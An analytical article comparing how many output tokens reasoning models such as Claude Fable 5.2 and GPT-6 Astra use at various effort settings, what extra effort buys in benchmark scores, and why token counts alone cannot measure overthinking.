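Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* reports that Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, wrote a total of 275 million output tokens at the highest effort setting, compared with a median of 72.8 million for comparable models. Its score of 65 was the highest of all 74 models. GPT-6 Astra wrote 54.3 million tokens and scored 57, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*. Going by these two models alone, the most capable models would seem to write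 the most.

A wider comparison doesn't support that. The Brooks Review's *How much intelligence does a dollar actually buy?* (2026) estimates tokens per task for eight models at their highest setting in August. DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model, scored 50 and used the most tokens, about 78,000. Kimi K3, also open-weight, scored 57 with about 48,000, and GLM-5.2 scored 51 with 43,000. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59 with about 26,000. Most of these figures depend on the author's estimate of the number of tasks, but that has little effect on the ratios.

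For Google's models, the closest published comparison is of cost. According to Artificial Analysis, Gemini 4 Neon scored slightly higher than Gemini 4 Carbon and cost about 17% less per task. Cost depends on token prices as well as token counts, so this doesn't show how many tokens either model used.

### What higher effort buys

Companies now leave much of the choice of effort to users. In September, Artificial Analysis ran Claude Fable 5.1 at all five of its effort settings. From the lowest setting to the highest, total output rose about eleven times, from 13.1 million tokens to 143.7 million, while the score rose eight points, from 58 to 66. The last step, from "xhigh" to "max", added one point.

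The comparison between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5 also depends on the effort setting. With both at maximum effort, Fable 5.1 used about 70% more tokens, but at one of its lower settings it scored at least as well as Fable 5 with no more tokens. So its higher total at maximum effort mostly reflects how long Anthropic lets the model run at that setting.

Sometimes the highest settings do slightly worse. Claude Opus 5 has five levels with "high" as the default, as *Claude Debuts Another Opus* notes. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports a test by the company Vals.ai on programming tasks:

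| Effort | Low | Medium | High | Xhigh | Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 76.7% | 82.0% | 89.8% | 88.3% | 88.4% |

A drop of 1.5 points could be chance. Vals.ai also found that the two highest settings tended to produce more complex solutions with more errors, which would be a real drawback of extra effort.

Anthropic warned users about overthinking in Opus 4.6. According to thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Anthropic more recently advised running most tasks on Claude Opus 5.5 at medium effort and moving up to Fable 5.2 only when needed. A medium default can be sensible even for a model that doesn't overthink, since most tasks don't justify the cost of higher effort.

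### What token counts leave open

Token counts from different months are hard to compare. Fable 5.1's published score fell from 66 to 53 between 1 and 9 September 2026 because Artificial Analysis had changed the tests in its index, according to its announcement of the new index version. Fable 5.2's 275 million tokens therefore can't be compared with Fable 5.1's 143.7 million.

Companies also change how they divide text into tokens. With Claude Opus 4.7, the same text came to about 30% more tokens than before, according to The Decoder. If the same is true of Sonnet 5, its 40% rise in tokens over Sonnet 4.6 amounts to only about 8% more text.

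Even an exact token count would not isolate overthinking, because it also includes the reasoning a task required, the code the model wrote and the commands it gave to other software. Measuring the overthinking separately would require forced-answer probes on the full traces, and none of these figures comes with that measurement.

The missing information about training matters most, because OpenAI's token counts could be falling for opposite reasons. Stronger models may need fewer steps, as Wu and colleagues predict, in which case overthinking is fading by itself. Or OpenAI may be training each generation more strongly to be brief, in which case the underlying tendency to overthink could be growing while training suppresses it. GPT-6 Astra also costs two and a half times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol. If that is because it is a larger model, it does more computation per token and may do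 some work internally that GPT-5.6 Sol writes out. A developer could distinguish between these possibilities by training models of several sizes with and without the pressure to be brief, and publishing the results.
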